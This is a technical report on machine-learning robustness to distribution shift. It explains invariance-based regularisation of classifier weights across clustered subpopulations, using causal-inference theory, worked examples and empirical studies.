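# Penalising classifier weights that vary across subpopulations, for accuracy on shifted test data

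## Classifiers, shifted test data and regularisation

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to a class, such as dog or cat. An algorithm fits the function to labelled examples, called the training data, and users then apply it to new inputs. Training data often mix subpopulations with different distributions, such as breeds of dog or the patients of different hospitals. A classifier trained on the mixture can depend on a correlation that holds in some subpopulations but not in others, and its accuracy then drops when new data contain them in different proportions. Some methods address this by comparing what a classifier learns from each subpopulation and penalising the differences.

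### Logistic regression and its features

The simplest classifiers are linear. Each input is a list of numbers, its features, x = (x₁, …, x_d). The classifier multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the products together with a constant w₀, the bias term, to get a score s = w₀ + w·x. Logistic regression then turns the score into a probability with the sigmoid function:

P(dog | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

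A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. Raising feature j by one unit adds w_j to the score, which multiplies the odds of dog against cat by exp(w_j). A weight therefore measures how strongly and in which direction a feature affects the prediction when the other features are held fixed, so comparing weights between subpopulations is informative.

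Fitting means choosing the weights that minimise a loss. Write yᵢ = 1 if example i is a dog, yᵢ = 0 if it is a cat, and pᵢ for the probability of dog that the classifier assigns to it. The loss, known as cross-entropy, is

L(w) = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

A dog with pᵢ = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a dog with pᵢ = 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss is zero, which gives Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ = 0. For every feature, the errors weighted by that feature cancel out over the whole training set, but they need not cancel within each subpopulation. The classifier may give a feature too much weight for one subpopulation and too little for another, because the pooled fit uses a single weight that is a compromise between them.

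Raw pixels make poor features for a linear classifier of animal photographs, because a single pixel carries almost no information about the animal. The usual solution is to take features from a neural network already trained on a large collection of labelled images. The last layer of such a network is a linear classifier for the original classes, and removing it leaves its inputs, which can serve as features for a new classifier. Casteels and Hellinckx (2020), in *Exploiting non-i.i.d. data towards more robust machine learning algorithms*, did this with ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and obtained 2,048 features per photograph. They then converted these features to principal components, combinations that are uncorrelated over the training set, because correlated features can make individual weights unstable. Features of this kind can encode grass and sofas as well as ears and muzzles,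 and the logistic regression trained on them will use whichever lower the loss.

### What a regularisation term does

With thousands of features, some set of weights may separate the training classes perfectly. In that case the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and the fit has no finite solution. Even without perfect separation, some weights will mostly reflect accidents of the sample. A regularisation term is an addition to the loss that puts a price on certain weights. L2 regularisation, the most common choice, charges for their squared length:

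L(w) + λ‖w‖², where ‖w‖² = w₁² + … + w_d²

The user sets the hyperparameter λ before fitting. With λ = 0 the penalty has no effect. For λ > 0, the new minimum satisfies Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ = 2λw, so each weight is proportional to the sum, over the training examples, of the remaining error times that weight's feature. As λ grows, all the weights shrink towards zero. The penalty doesn't include the bias term, so a classifier fitted with a very large λ assigns nearly the same probability to every input, which is the share of dogs in the training data.

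Practitioners usually choose a λ between these extremes by cross-validation. They split the training set at random into several parts, fit the classifier to all parts but one, and measure its error on the part left out. They repeat this for each part and for many values of λ, then keep the value with the lowest average error. Because the split is random, each part has roughly the same mix of subpopulations as the rest, so the procedure selects a λ that suits new data of the same kind.

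L2 also penalises weights by size alone. It penalises a feature whose relation to the label reverses between subpopulations exactly as much as a feature with an equal weight whose relation to the label holds in all of them. The penalties in this report replace or supplement L2 with a term that depends on how the weights vary across subpopulations.

### Two ways for test data to differ

Standard learning theory assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Every example, in training and in later use, comes from one distribution P(x, y), and no draw affects another. Under this assumption, the error on a random held-out sample is a fair estimate of the error in use. Practitioners often arrange their data to fit the assumption better. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.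 The original images came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Shuffling also removed information about what stays stable from writer to writer.

The assumption often fails outside such benchmarks. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses the term dataset shift for any difference between the training and test joint distributions of x and y. Since P(x, y) = P(y | x)P(x), the shift can come from a change in either factor.

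In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but the relation between input and label, P(y | x), does not. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier trained only on photographs and tested only on cartoons. In concept shift, P(y | x) itself changes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate both with a single feature. In training, the inputs lie around −2 and 2, and the positive class lies to the right of zero. Moving the inputs to around −1 and 1 under the same labelling rule is covariate shift. Leaving the inputs where they were and making the positive class a band around zero is concept shift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) cites a real case of concept shift in medicine, where after 2020 a radiologist might label as COVID-19 pneumonia a chest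 X-ray pattern that earlier counted as bacterial pneumonia.

According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), most shifts in computer vision are changes in the inputs, where people label different images consistently. In tabular data, changes in P(y | x) are more common, because tables omit variables that affect the outcome and these variables differ between places.

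Covariate shift and concept shift cannot always be cleanly separated. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that a shift in P(y | x) is not well defined where test inputs lie outside the range of the training data. If no training photograph resembles a cartoon, the training distribution doesn't determine P(dog | cartoon), so there is nothing to compare the new value with. No method can handle every shift, either. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes the extreme case in which the inputs stay the same and every label flips, which nobody could detect from the inputs alone. Every method for shifted data therefore assumes that something will stay the same. The penalties on varying weights assume that whatever is constant across the training subpopulations will remain constant in the test data.

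### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the assumption with a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network trained on them can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, but it then misclassifies a cow on a beach. The animal's shape is the causal feature, tied to what makes the animal a cow. The background is a spurious feature because its link with the label holds in the training data but can change or vanish elsewhere.

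Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, give numbers for the example. They suppose two environments, meaning groups of examples whose origin is known. In the first, 95% of the animals stand on their usual ground (grass for cows, sand for camels), and in the second 70% do. If cows and camels are equally common, a classifier that uses only the background is right 95% of the time in the first environment and 70% in the second. Where every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass, it is always wrong. The probability that an animal on grass is a cow is also 95%, 70% and 0% in these three cases, so P(y | x) changes when x is the background alone, which is concept shift in the one feature the classifier uses. The same change is covariate shift when x is the whole picture, because the animal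 shown still determines the label and P(y | x) stays the same.

Gu and colleagues add a third feature, the temperature or time at which the photograph was taken, which has no bearing on the species. Including it only makes the estimates a little noisier, and L2 is good at reducing that noise. The background, by contrast, does correlate with the label in the training data, and a larger sample from the same sources would confirm this. The difference between 95% in one environment and 70% in the other shows that the correlation is unstable, but pooling the two environments hides that difference. Gu and colleagues also point out that a classifier without the background may do worse than one with it wherever more than half of the animals stand on their usual ground.

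L2 can even favour the wrong feature. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the cows and camels example into artificial data in which the animal features have values a hundred times smaller than the background features, and calls the problem difficult for most forms of regularisation. It is difficult for L2 because an animal feature needs a weight a hundred times larger to change the score as much as a background feature does. L2 penalises the square of the weight, so the penalty is ten thousand times larger.

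The example of the cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). A commercial image service correctly labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture, but its top five labels for two pictures of cows on beaches did not include "cow". *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) wrongly says that Beery and colleagues trained a network to tell camels from cows. Beery and colleagues took their measurements from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Their animal classifier had an error of 19.06% at camera locations from its training set and 41.04% at new locations in the same region. The overall proportions of the species were similar in the two groups, so a change in class frequencies probably does not explain the gap. When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, the errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. The error at new locations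 was still more than double, so the scenery outside the crop cannot be the only cause.

### Measuring performance with AUC

Accuracy depends on the threshold at which a score counts as "dog", and a threshold that works well on the training data may work badly on shifted data. Many studies of shifted data therefore report the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of positives that the classifier correctly identifies against the share of negatives that it wrongly labels positive. The AUC equals the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose three dogs score 3, 1 and 0, and two cats score 2 and −1. The dog scores higher in four of the six dog-cat pairs, so the AUC is 4/6, or about 0.67. A perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

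Multiplying all weights by a positive number k does not change the AUC. The sigmoid is increasing, so ranking examples by probability gives the same order as ranking them by score. The scores of a dog i and a cat j differ by w·(xᵢ − xⱼ), since the bias term cancels. Replacing w with kw multiplies this difference by k and keeps its sign, so every pair stays in the same order.

A penalty that only shortened the weight vector would therefore not change the AUC. To change it, a penalty must change the vector's direction, that is, the weights relative to one another. L2 does this in general, because it shrinks weakly supported weights by a larger proportion than well supported ones. Comparing L2 with another penalty by AUC thus compares only the directions of their weight vectors. AUC does not measure whether the probabilities are right, a limitation that Google's *ROC and AUC*, a page for learners,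 also notes. For example, dividing scores of 2 and 1 by ten changes the probabilities from 0.88 and 0.73 to 0.55 and 0.52 but leaves the ranking unchanged.

### The method in five steps

In the version of Casteels and Hellinckx, the whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Pass every image through a pretrained network and keep the features.
2. Split the training set into clusters, groups of similar examples that an algorithm forms and that are meant to stand for subpopulations.
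3. Fit a separate logistic regression to each cluster.
4. Fit one final classifier to all the training data, with a penalty that grows as its weights depart from those of the separate fits.
5. Measure the AUC on an out-of-distribution test set, one with a different distribution from the training data, and compare it with that of an L2-regularised classifier.

The idea behind the fourth step comes from causal statistics. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015, in print 2016), Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed invariant causal prediction, a search for models that predict equally well across different experimental settings. Arjovsky and colleagues applied the principle to features that a network learns and called this invariant risk minimisation, but they still needed training data from separate environments. Casteels and Hellinckx removed that requirement in October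 2020 by using clusters from a single training set instead of environments.

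## Why a stable correlation may be a causal one

The case for penalising weights that vary across subpopulations rests on a claim about causes, which Peters and colleagues made precise. If subpopulations differ only because something has changed variables other than the label, the label depends on its direct causes in the same way in all of them, but its relation to its own effects, and to anything else correlated with it, can change. A correlation that holds equally in every subpopulation may therefore be causal. However, the penalties rely on the converse of the claim, and a correlation can be stable without being causal.

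### Why direct causes are invariant

The claim uses a structural equation model, a list of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and random noise. A much simplified model of smoking, lung disease and coughing would be:

smoking ← noise

disease ← a · smoking + noise

cough ← s · disease + noise

An intervention replaces one or more of these equations and leaves the others unchanged. A tobacco tax changes the equation for smoking, and a new cough medicine changes the equation for cough. Neither changes the equation for disease, so people who smoke a given amount are as likely to fall ill as before. But both change the chance that someone with a cough has the disease, the medicine by stopping some ill people from coughing and the tax by making the disease rarer.

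For a linear model, Peters and colleagues write the label in environment e as

Yᵉ = μ + w*·Xᵉ + εᵉ

where w* is non-zero only for a set S* of features. The features may have any distribution in each environment. The weights w* and the distribution of the noise εᵉ must be the same in all of them, and the noise must be independent of the features in S*. The direct causes of the label form such a set under these conditions:

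- No intervention acts on the label itself. A hospital that starts to diagnose the disease at a lower threshold changes the equation for disease.
- No hidden variable influences both the label and its direct causes. A cause missing from the data does no harm if it is independent of the other causes and has the same distribution everywhere, since it then acts as noise.
- The label does not influence its own causes.

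No intervention changes the equation that determines the label from its direct causes, so that equation is the same in every environment. The relationship between the label and an indirect cause can vary. For example, the price of cigarettes affects disease only through smoking, so the link between price and disease is weaker in a country where smokers respond less to price.

### Invariant causal prediction

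Invariant causal prediction uses this claim to search for causes in four steps.

1. Take a subset of the features and regress the label on it.
2. Test whether the weights and the variance of the remaining error are the same in every environment, and discard the subset if they are not.
3. Repeat this for every subset, including the empty one.
4. Return only the features that belong to all the surviving subsets.

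If the assumptions hold, the true set of causes passes the tests with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the user has chosen. Whenever it passes, the last step returns only features that belong to it, so the method guarantees that the chance of returning even one non-cause is at most α.

Data from gene-knockout experiments illustrate the test. The activity of one gene varied more when the experimenters had disabled other genes than when they had not, so the empty set of predictors failed the test. Once Peters and colleagues took the activity of a second gene into account, they found no significant difference between the two conditions. The second gene is therefore a plausible cause, although subsets without it might also pass.

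The drawback of this guarantee is that the method often returns no features. With only one environment there is nothing to compare, so the method can't rule out the empty set, and its answer is empty. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that the method can recover all the direct causes if, for every feature, there is an intervention that targets only that feature and changes its mean or variance. Weaker conditions are enough in some cases, but Gu and colleagues note that the answer easily becomes empty when there are too few interventions.

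*Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (2023) extends the search for direct causes to other kinds of outcome, including survival times, and applies it to SUPPORT2, a dataset of seriously ill hospital patients. The model with all predictors was not invariant across environments defined by the number of accompanying illnesses, but two versions of the search both returned age and cancer as plausible direct causes of the time to death.

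A less cautious rule is to keep the largest invariant set instead of what all the invariant sets have in common. For this, the environments must expose every misleading feature. Gu and colleagues call a feature misleading, or "endogenously spurious", if it isn't in S* but correlates, on average over the environments, with the error that remains after the best prediction from S*. Write G for the set of such features and β(e, S) for the best linear weights in environment e when only the features in S are available. The identification condition is then:

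for every S that contains a member of G, there are environments e and e′ with β(e, S) ≠ β(e′, S)

The condition requires every feature set containing a misleading feature, even one that also includes true causes, to give different fits in at least two subpopulations. Since d features form 2ᵈ subsets, nobody can check them one by one when d is 2,048, and Gu and colleagues prove that no fast general shortcut exists unless P = NP.

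### A spurious feature with a constant weight

The condition can fail in a very small model. Gu and colleagues give an example with one cause X₁ and one effect X₂ of the label Y:

X₁ ← √0.5 · ε₁

Y ← X₁ + √0.5 · ε₀

X₂ ← s · Y + ε₂

The ε are independent standard normal variables. The strength s of the effect is 0.5 in the first environment and 2 in the second, and nothing else changes. The example gives only the invariant feature sets, but the weights and errors in this table follow from its equations.

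| Features in the regression | Quantity | s = 0.5 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | weight of X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| | error variance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₂ alone | weight of X₂ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| | error variance | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| X₁ and X₂ | weight of X₁ | 0.889 | 0.333 |
| | weight of X₂ | 0.222 | 0.333 |
| | error variance | 0.444 | 0.167 |

Used alone, the cause has a weight of 1 in both environments, as the theory predicts, but the effect, X₂, also has a constant weight. Its covariance with Y is s and its variance is s² + 1, so its weight is s/(s² + 1), which is the same for any s and its reciprocal. The set {X₂} therefore violates the identification condition, because it contains a misleading feature and still gives the same fit in both environments. In a third environment with s = 1, X₂ would have a weight of 0.5, which would show that its weight is not stable.

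The error variance also shows that X₂ is not a cause, because it falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The test of Peters and colleagues compares error variances, so it would discard {X₂}, given enough data. A penalty that compares only weights cannot detect this change. The full search would not find the cause either. Y has mean 0 and variance 1 in both environments, so the empty set passes the test and the method returns nothing.

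With both features in the regression, the weights are 2/(2 + s²) for X₁ and s/(2 + s²) for X₂. As s grows, X₂ measures Y more accurately and the regression relies less on X₁. Between the environments, the weight of the cause, X₁, falls by 0.556, while the weight of the spurious feature, X₂, rises by 0.111. Anyone who compared these weights one at a time would conclude that the cause is five times as unstable as the effect, although the equation linking the cause to the label is the same in both environments.

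Invariance is therefore a property of a set of features. A cause has a constant weight when the other features in the regression also belong to an invariant set, but adding one unstable effect can change all the other weights. This matters for the method of Casteels and Hellinckx because each of their cluster classifiers uses all the features.

The choice of features also affects predictions. Suppose s is −2 in the test data. A regression on X₁ alone still has a mean squared error of 0.5. Pooling equal amounts of data from the two training environments gives weights of 0.667 for X₁ and 0.267 for X₂, and this fit has an error of 1.62. The fit on X₂ alone has an error of 3.4. Both fits that use X₂ are worse than always predicting the mean, which has an error of 1.

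### When the label causes the features

In many classification problems, none of the features is a cause of the label. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of problem in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. The text of a product review influences how many readers mark it as helpful, so a classifier that predicts those votes from the text is predicting an effect from its cause. A film critic's rating influences the text of the review, so a classifier that predicts the rating from the text is predicting a cause from its effect.

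A person who labels a photograph of an animal bases the label on the picture, so the picture can be treated as a cause of the label. It can also be treated as an effect, because the animal's species determines features such as its ears and muzzle. On the second view, no feature is a direct cause of the label, so the result of Peters and colleagues gives no reason to keep any feature.

Another assumption can take its place: for some features, the distribution given the label, P(xⱼ | y), is the same everywhere. If the features are also independent of one another within each class, Bayes' rule gives

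log-odds of y = 1 given x = log [P(y = 1)/P(y = 0)] + Σⱼ log [P(xⱼ | y = 1)/P(xⱼ | y = 0)]

Each feature has its own term, so a change in one feature's link with the label alters only that term. A change in the class frequencies alters only the first term, which belongs to the bias. In Gu and colleagues' example of cows and camels, suppose that the background is coded as 1 for grass and 0 for sand, and that it is independent of body shape within each species. In the environment where 95% of the animals stand on their usual ground, the background has a logistic regression weight of 2 · log(0.95/0.05), or 5.89. In the environment where 70% do, the weight is 1.69. The weight of body shape is the same in both, so comparing single weights identifies the spurious feature in this example.

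The argument requires the features to be independent within each class. If background and shape are correlated among the cows, their terms do not separate, and a change in the background can also shift the weight of the shape. Casteels and Hellinckx use principal components, which are uncorrelated over the whole training set but not necessarily within each class.

Veitch and colleagues show that the causal direction between features and label also determines which invariance a classifier should satisfy. Let Z be an attribute that should not influence the prediction, such as the genre of a film. If the label causes the features, a classifier that ignores Z must give outputs that are independent of Z within each class. If the features cause the label and a hidden common cause links Z to the label, the outputs must be independent of Z over all the data. These requirements are generally incompatible,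 and a penalty that enforces the wrong one may keep the spurious correlation or discard useful information.

### Stable but spurious, causal but unstable

A correlation can also be spurious yet never vary in the training data. If 95% of the animals stood on their usual ground in every environment, the background would pass any test of invariance. Selection can produce such a correlation, as in an example from Veitch and colleagues where the training set includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre predicts the rating. The same link may appear in every subpopulation filtered this way, but it disappears when the classifier has to rate all films.

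Causal effects can also differ between places. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, cite research suggesting that smaller classes improve teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less so in California. They call such variation "the rule rather than the exception" in social science. A penalty on varying weights would shrink the weight of class size, even though class size is a cause. That may be sensible for prediction in a third state, but the size of the penalty is then not evidence of which features are causal.

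A linear model's weights can also vary across subpopulations while the mechanism stays the same. Suppose Y = X² everywhere, and X is normally distributed around 1 in one subpopulation and around 3 in another. The best straight line has a slope of 2 in the first and 6 in the second. Slopes differ like this whenever a linear fit approximates a curve and the subpopulations occupy different parts of it. Clusters formed by an algorithm are likely to occupy different parts of the curve, because the algorithm groups similar inputs together.

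In logistic regression, a feature's fitted weight can also vary across subpopulations when its effect, with other features held fixed, is the same in all of them. Suppose the log-odds of dog are 2x + u in every subpopulation, where x is 0 or 1 and u is a feature missing from the data and independent of x. In a subpopulation where u is always 0, the fitted weight of x is 2. In one where u is −3 or 3 with equal probability, the probability of dog averages 0.5 for x = 0 and 0.63 for x = 1, so the fitted weight is only 0.54.

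A hidden common cause can make the weight on a causal feature vary, even in a correct linear model. Suppose a hidden variable H with variance 1 raises both X and Y, so that X = H + noise and Y = X + H + noise. Raising X by one unit always raises Y by one unit, but the regression slope is 1 plus the reciprocal of the variance of X. The slope is 1.5 if the noise in X has variance 1, and 1.25 if it has variance 3. Peters and colleagues analyse a model of this type in which the environment changes X. Their search then rejects every set of features, so it identifies no causes, true or false.

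### Nastl and Hardt's test of causal predictors

How often real data meet the assumptions is an empirical question. Nastl and Hardt tested the idea on 16 classification tasks with tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task divides naturally into environments, which they call domains. For income, the domains are US regions, with New England as the test domain. For unemployment, the domains are levels of education, with people without a high-school diploma as the test domain.

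The researchers sorted the features by hand, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it. The "arguably causal" set also includes features that plausibly affect the label or whose influence may run both ways. In five tasks they also identified anti-causal features, which the label affects. Of the 25 features in the diabetes task, four are causal, including education and sex. Seventeen are arguably causal, counting those four and others such as obesity. Six are anti-causal, including high blood pressure.

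For each feature set, they trained a range of models, from tree ensembles to neural networks, and tuned them only on data from the training domains. The main results used about 42,000 trained models, and the robustness tests used another 468,000.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| All features against causal features, accuracy in training and test domains | all features at least as good in 16 of 16 tasks, up to error bars |
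| Arguably causal against causal features, same measure | arguably causal at least as good in 16 of 16, up to error bars |
| Models with causal features only | essentially predicted the majority class in 7 of 16 |
| Loss of accuracy from training to test domain | significantly smaller with all features than with causal ones in 7 of 16 |
| Adding anti-causal features to the causal or arguably causal ones | better accuracy in the test domain in 5 of 5 |

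The drop in accuracy on shifted data is the result most directly relevant to invariance. If causal features were less informative but more stable, their accuracy would start lower but fall less. Their accuracy fell less in only one task, predicting hospital deaths, and there the model with causal features simply predicted the majority class.

Part of the difference in accuracy is to be expected because the causal sets are small. For hospital deaths, five of 7,491 features counted as causal. The arguably causal sets offer a fairer comparison. In 15 of 16 tasks, their loss of accuracy was indistinguishable from the loss when using all features. Choosing features by their causal role therefore made little difference to stability in these data.

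Automatic methods did no better than the manual selection. Eight tasks had enough training domains for methods that look for invariance during training, such as invariant risk minimisation. None of these methods beat ordinary models that used the arguably causal features on any of the eight tasks. Invariant causal prediction returned a feature in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it.

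They also checked whether errors in their sorting of features could explain the results. They removed single features from the causal set and drew 500 random feature subsets per task, and almost none of the resulting subsets beat the full set of features in the test domain. The exceptions came from ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. Models did better in the test domain without the feature that records which skill the question tests, although that skill clearly affects the answer.

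Nastl and Hardt think such data rarely meet the theory's assumptions, so they do not believe their findings refute it. Their theoretical bound concerns the worst case over arbitrarily large interventions on the features, and in their simulations causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift. They also suggest a reason why using all features works. If the domains contain the same cases in different proportions, the best classifier in one domain is the best in all. This is correct when the proportions depend only on the inputs, as in covariate shift, but it cannot be the full explanation if P(y | x) often changes in tabular data, as *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* maintains.

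### Replies and later work

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, dispute what the experiment tested. For three of the tasks with the largest gaps, they examined Nastl and Hardt's own measurements of concept shift for each feature. Many features in the causal groups, such as place of birth and race in the income task, had the largest shifts, and many of the other features had almost none. Machlanski and colleagues infer that Nastl and Hardt had misclassified some features or that hidden variables were distorting the relationships. On this reading, a model with all features did well because it could use stable non-causal ones.

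The measurements support the second point better than the first. If the shift is the change in P(y | xⱼ) for one feature at a time, a feature correctly classified as a cause can show a large shift, because the label's other causes may be distributed differently in the test domain. Only the distribution of the label given all its causes has to stay the same. The objection also gives little help to someone who must choose features in advance, since measuring the shifts requires labelled data from the test domain.

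Machlanski and colleagues add a simulation in which the label depends on a causal feature and on several others that they call non-causal. A linear regression on all features was more accurate when the non-causal features kept their relation to the label in the test data, but a regression on the causal feature alone was more accurate when that relation changed sign. This confirms the logic of the theory, but they chose the reversal themselves, so the simulation does not show how often reversals occur in real data.

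Causal features have done better where someone had intervened on the features. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) describes a lung cancer case study with models trained on an observational study. The model with all features was slightly more accurate in another observational study, but the causal model was more accurate in a randomised trial. In experiments on gene activity, *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) found that when an intervention had changed a non-causal predictor, predicting from an invariant subset led to less severe errors than pooling the data. The theory describes these conditions, whereas the domains in Nastl and Hardt's tasks are regions and social groups that may differ in many ways at once.

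Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, accept that ordinary training often beats invariant methods on realistic benchmarks. They explain that the available environments are usually not enough to identify the invariant features, and that even a correctly identified set may predict poorly where the model is used. They therefore study the case where the user has a few labelled examples from the target population. Their method uses causal knowledge to list candidate feature sets, fits a linear regression for each on plentiful source data, and uses the target examples to help choose among them.

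In Kostin and colleagues' skin cancer example, the safe candidate feature set contains only causes of the disease. Another candidate adds a symptom that may or may not have the same relation to the disease in the target population. If it does, the larger set predicts better, but only target data can show whether it does. Kostin and colleagues prove that the choice is reliable when the candidates' errors on the target differ by more than roughly log(M)/n, where M is the number of candidates and n the number of labelled target examples, provided that the source data are plentiful and the feature distributions do not differ too much. Halving the difference doubles the number of examples needed. Large shifts tend to create large differences, so causal knowledge is most useful under large shifts. When the difference is below the threshold, no algorithm can reliably match the better candidate,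 even with two candidates and unlimited source data.

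## Finding subpopulations by clustering the inputs

Most training sets do not record which subpopulation each example belongs to. Nastl and Hardt could divide their tables by region or level of education because the tables had columns for these, but a folder of animal photographs usually has no such information. Casteels and Hellinckx therefore used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group photographs with similar features, and treated the groups as subpopulations. The meaning of a difference between two such groups depends on how the algorithm forms them.

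### k-means step by step

Each photograph is a point with 2,048 coordinates, one per network feature. k-means looks for k centres that make the total squared distance between the points and their nearest centres as small as possible:

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − m(xᵢ)‖², where m(xᵢ) is the centre nearest to xᵢ

1. Choose k, and take k photographs at random as the starting centres.
2. Assign every photograph to its nearest centre.
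3. Move each centre to the mean of the photographs assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no photograph changes cluster.

Suppose six photographs have a single feature, with values 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, and the starting centres are 0 and 1. The first cluster gets only the 0, and the second gets everything else, so its centre moves to 6. The point halfway between the centres is now 3, so the 1 and the 2 join the first cluster. The centres move to 1 and 9 and then stay there. The total squared distance from the values to their centres is now 4, down from 70 when the centres were 0 and 6.

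Neither step can increase the total, so the algorithm always stops, but it may stop at a poor solution. Practitioners usually run it from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest total. The numbers assigned to the clusters are arbitrary, since another start can produce the same clusters numbered differently.

### Features, scaling and the number of clusters

k-means has no information about which differences between photographs matter. Depending on the features, it may group dogs by breed, background or camera angle. In the experiment of Casteels and Hellinckx, the mix of breeds differed clearly between the five dog clusters, so the clusters partly followed breed, although five clusters cannot separate 120 breeds. Some methods cluster only part of the input, such as the questions in visual question answering, where a program answers questions about pictures.

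Scaling matters because features with a large variance dominate the distances. Converting the features to principal components does not change the distances if all components are kept, but rescaling the components to equal variance does. Equal variance prevents a few features from dominating the distances but gives more influence to features that are mostly noise. In *Poisson Subspace Clustering* (2026), standardising the features before k-means raised agreement with the true groups from 16.7 to 60.4 on artificial data but lowered it from 23.2 to 13.4 on data about wholesale customers. On this scale, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, and the number of clusters was the same before and after standardising.

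The number of clusters is also hard to choose. The total squared distance is no guide, because its minimum keeps falling as k grows and reaches zero when every photograph is its own cluster. Three common rules are:

- the elbow rule, which stops where a further cluster reduces the total only a little;
- the silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance a to its own cluster with its average distance b to the nearest other cluster, as (b − a)/max(a, b), and favours the k with the highest average;
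- the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges for every additional parameter.

On artificial data with three true groups in *Poisson Subspace Clustering*, these rules chose 7, 2 and 29 clusters. Standard rules can disagree this much, although those data were counts rather than image features. Casteels and Hellinckx used five clusters per class and tried no other number.

Many researchers reduce the number of features before clustering. *Dimensionally Reduced Open-World Clustering* (2025) does this with features from DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. In *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues found that their clusters typically improved when they used UMAP, which maps points to a few dimensions while keeping neighbours close. But clustering the raw values worked somewhat better for one set of 2,048 pretrained features.

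### Why clusters of inputs share one labelling rule

When k-means runs on all the data together, it assigns a photograph to a cluster by its features alone. Write c(x) for the cluster of input x. Then for every x in cluster c,

P(y | x, c(x) = c) = P(y | x)

because the cluster adds no information to x. Casteels and Hellinckx do not discuss this limit; the argument is an addition to their paper and needs only the definition of k-means. Clusters of this kind can differ by covariate shift but not by concept shift. Hospitals can differ in both ways. Two hospitals may label identical scans differently, so the name of the hospital can add information to the scan.

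If the log-odds of dog were a linear function of the features, and the features varied enough within each cluster, the classifiers fitted to different clusters would approach the same weights as the data grew. Differences between cluster weights therefore come from noise or from the limits of a linear model. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) proves the corresponding result for least-squares regression, where the slopes depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true response is nonlinear.

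Suppose the log-odds of dog are x₁ + 2x₁x₂ for all photographs, where x₁ is the length of the muzzle and x₂ is 1 for close-ups and 0 otherwise. If k-means separates the close-ups from the rest, logistic regression gives x₁ a weight of 3 in the close-ups and 1 in the other cluster. A penalty on varying weights would shrink the weight of muzzle length, even though the muzzle is part of the animal and the variation is not evidence about causes.

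This limit applies to the full set of features. The relation between the label and one feature alone, P(y | xⱼ), can differ between clusters, but Casteels and Hellinckx's cluster classifiers use all the features. The limit would also not apply if the clustering used information the classifier did not receive, such as the date of a photograph.

Comparing weights across clusters may still help under covariate shift, because a linear approximation with similar weights in several regions of the input space is more likely to work in a neighbouring region. This argument is about approximating a function, so it gives no reason to call the stable weights causal.

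### Sampling noise in small clusters

Noise alone can make cluster weights differ considerably. If a feature has standard deviation σ within a cluster of n examples, the standard error of its logistic regression weight is about 2/(σ√n) when the two classes are equally common and the weight is close to zero. The table below applies this formula to 2,000 examples, with σ = 1 and a true weight of 0.1 in every cluster.

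| Number of clusters | Examples per cluster | Standard error of the weight | Chance that a given cluster weight is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.045 | 1% |
| 5 | 400 | 0.10 | 16% |
| 20 | 100 | 0.20 | 31% |

With 20 clusters, we would expect about six to have a negative weight for a feature whose effect is positive and identical everywhere. Clustering also reduces σ, because it groups similar inputs. If σ falls to 0.5, the standard error doubles, and even with five clusters the chance of a negative weight is 31%.

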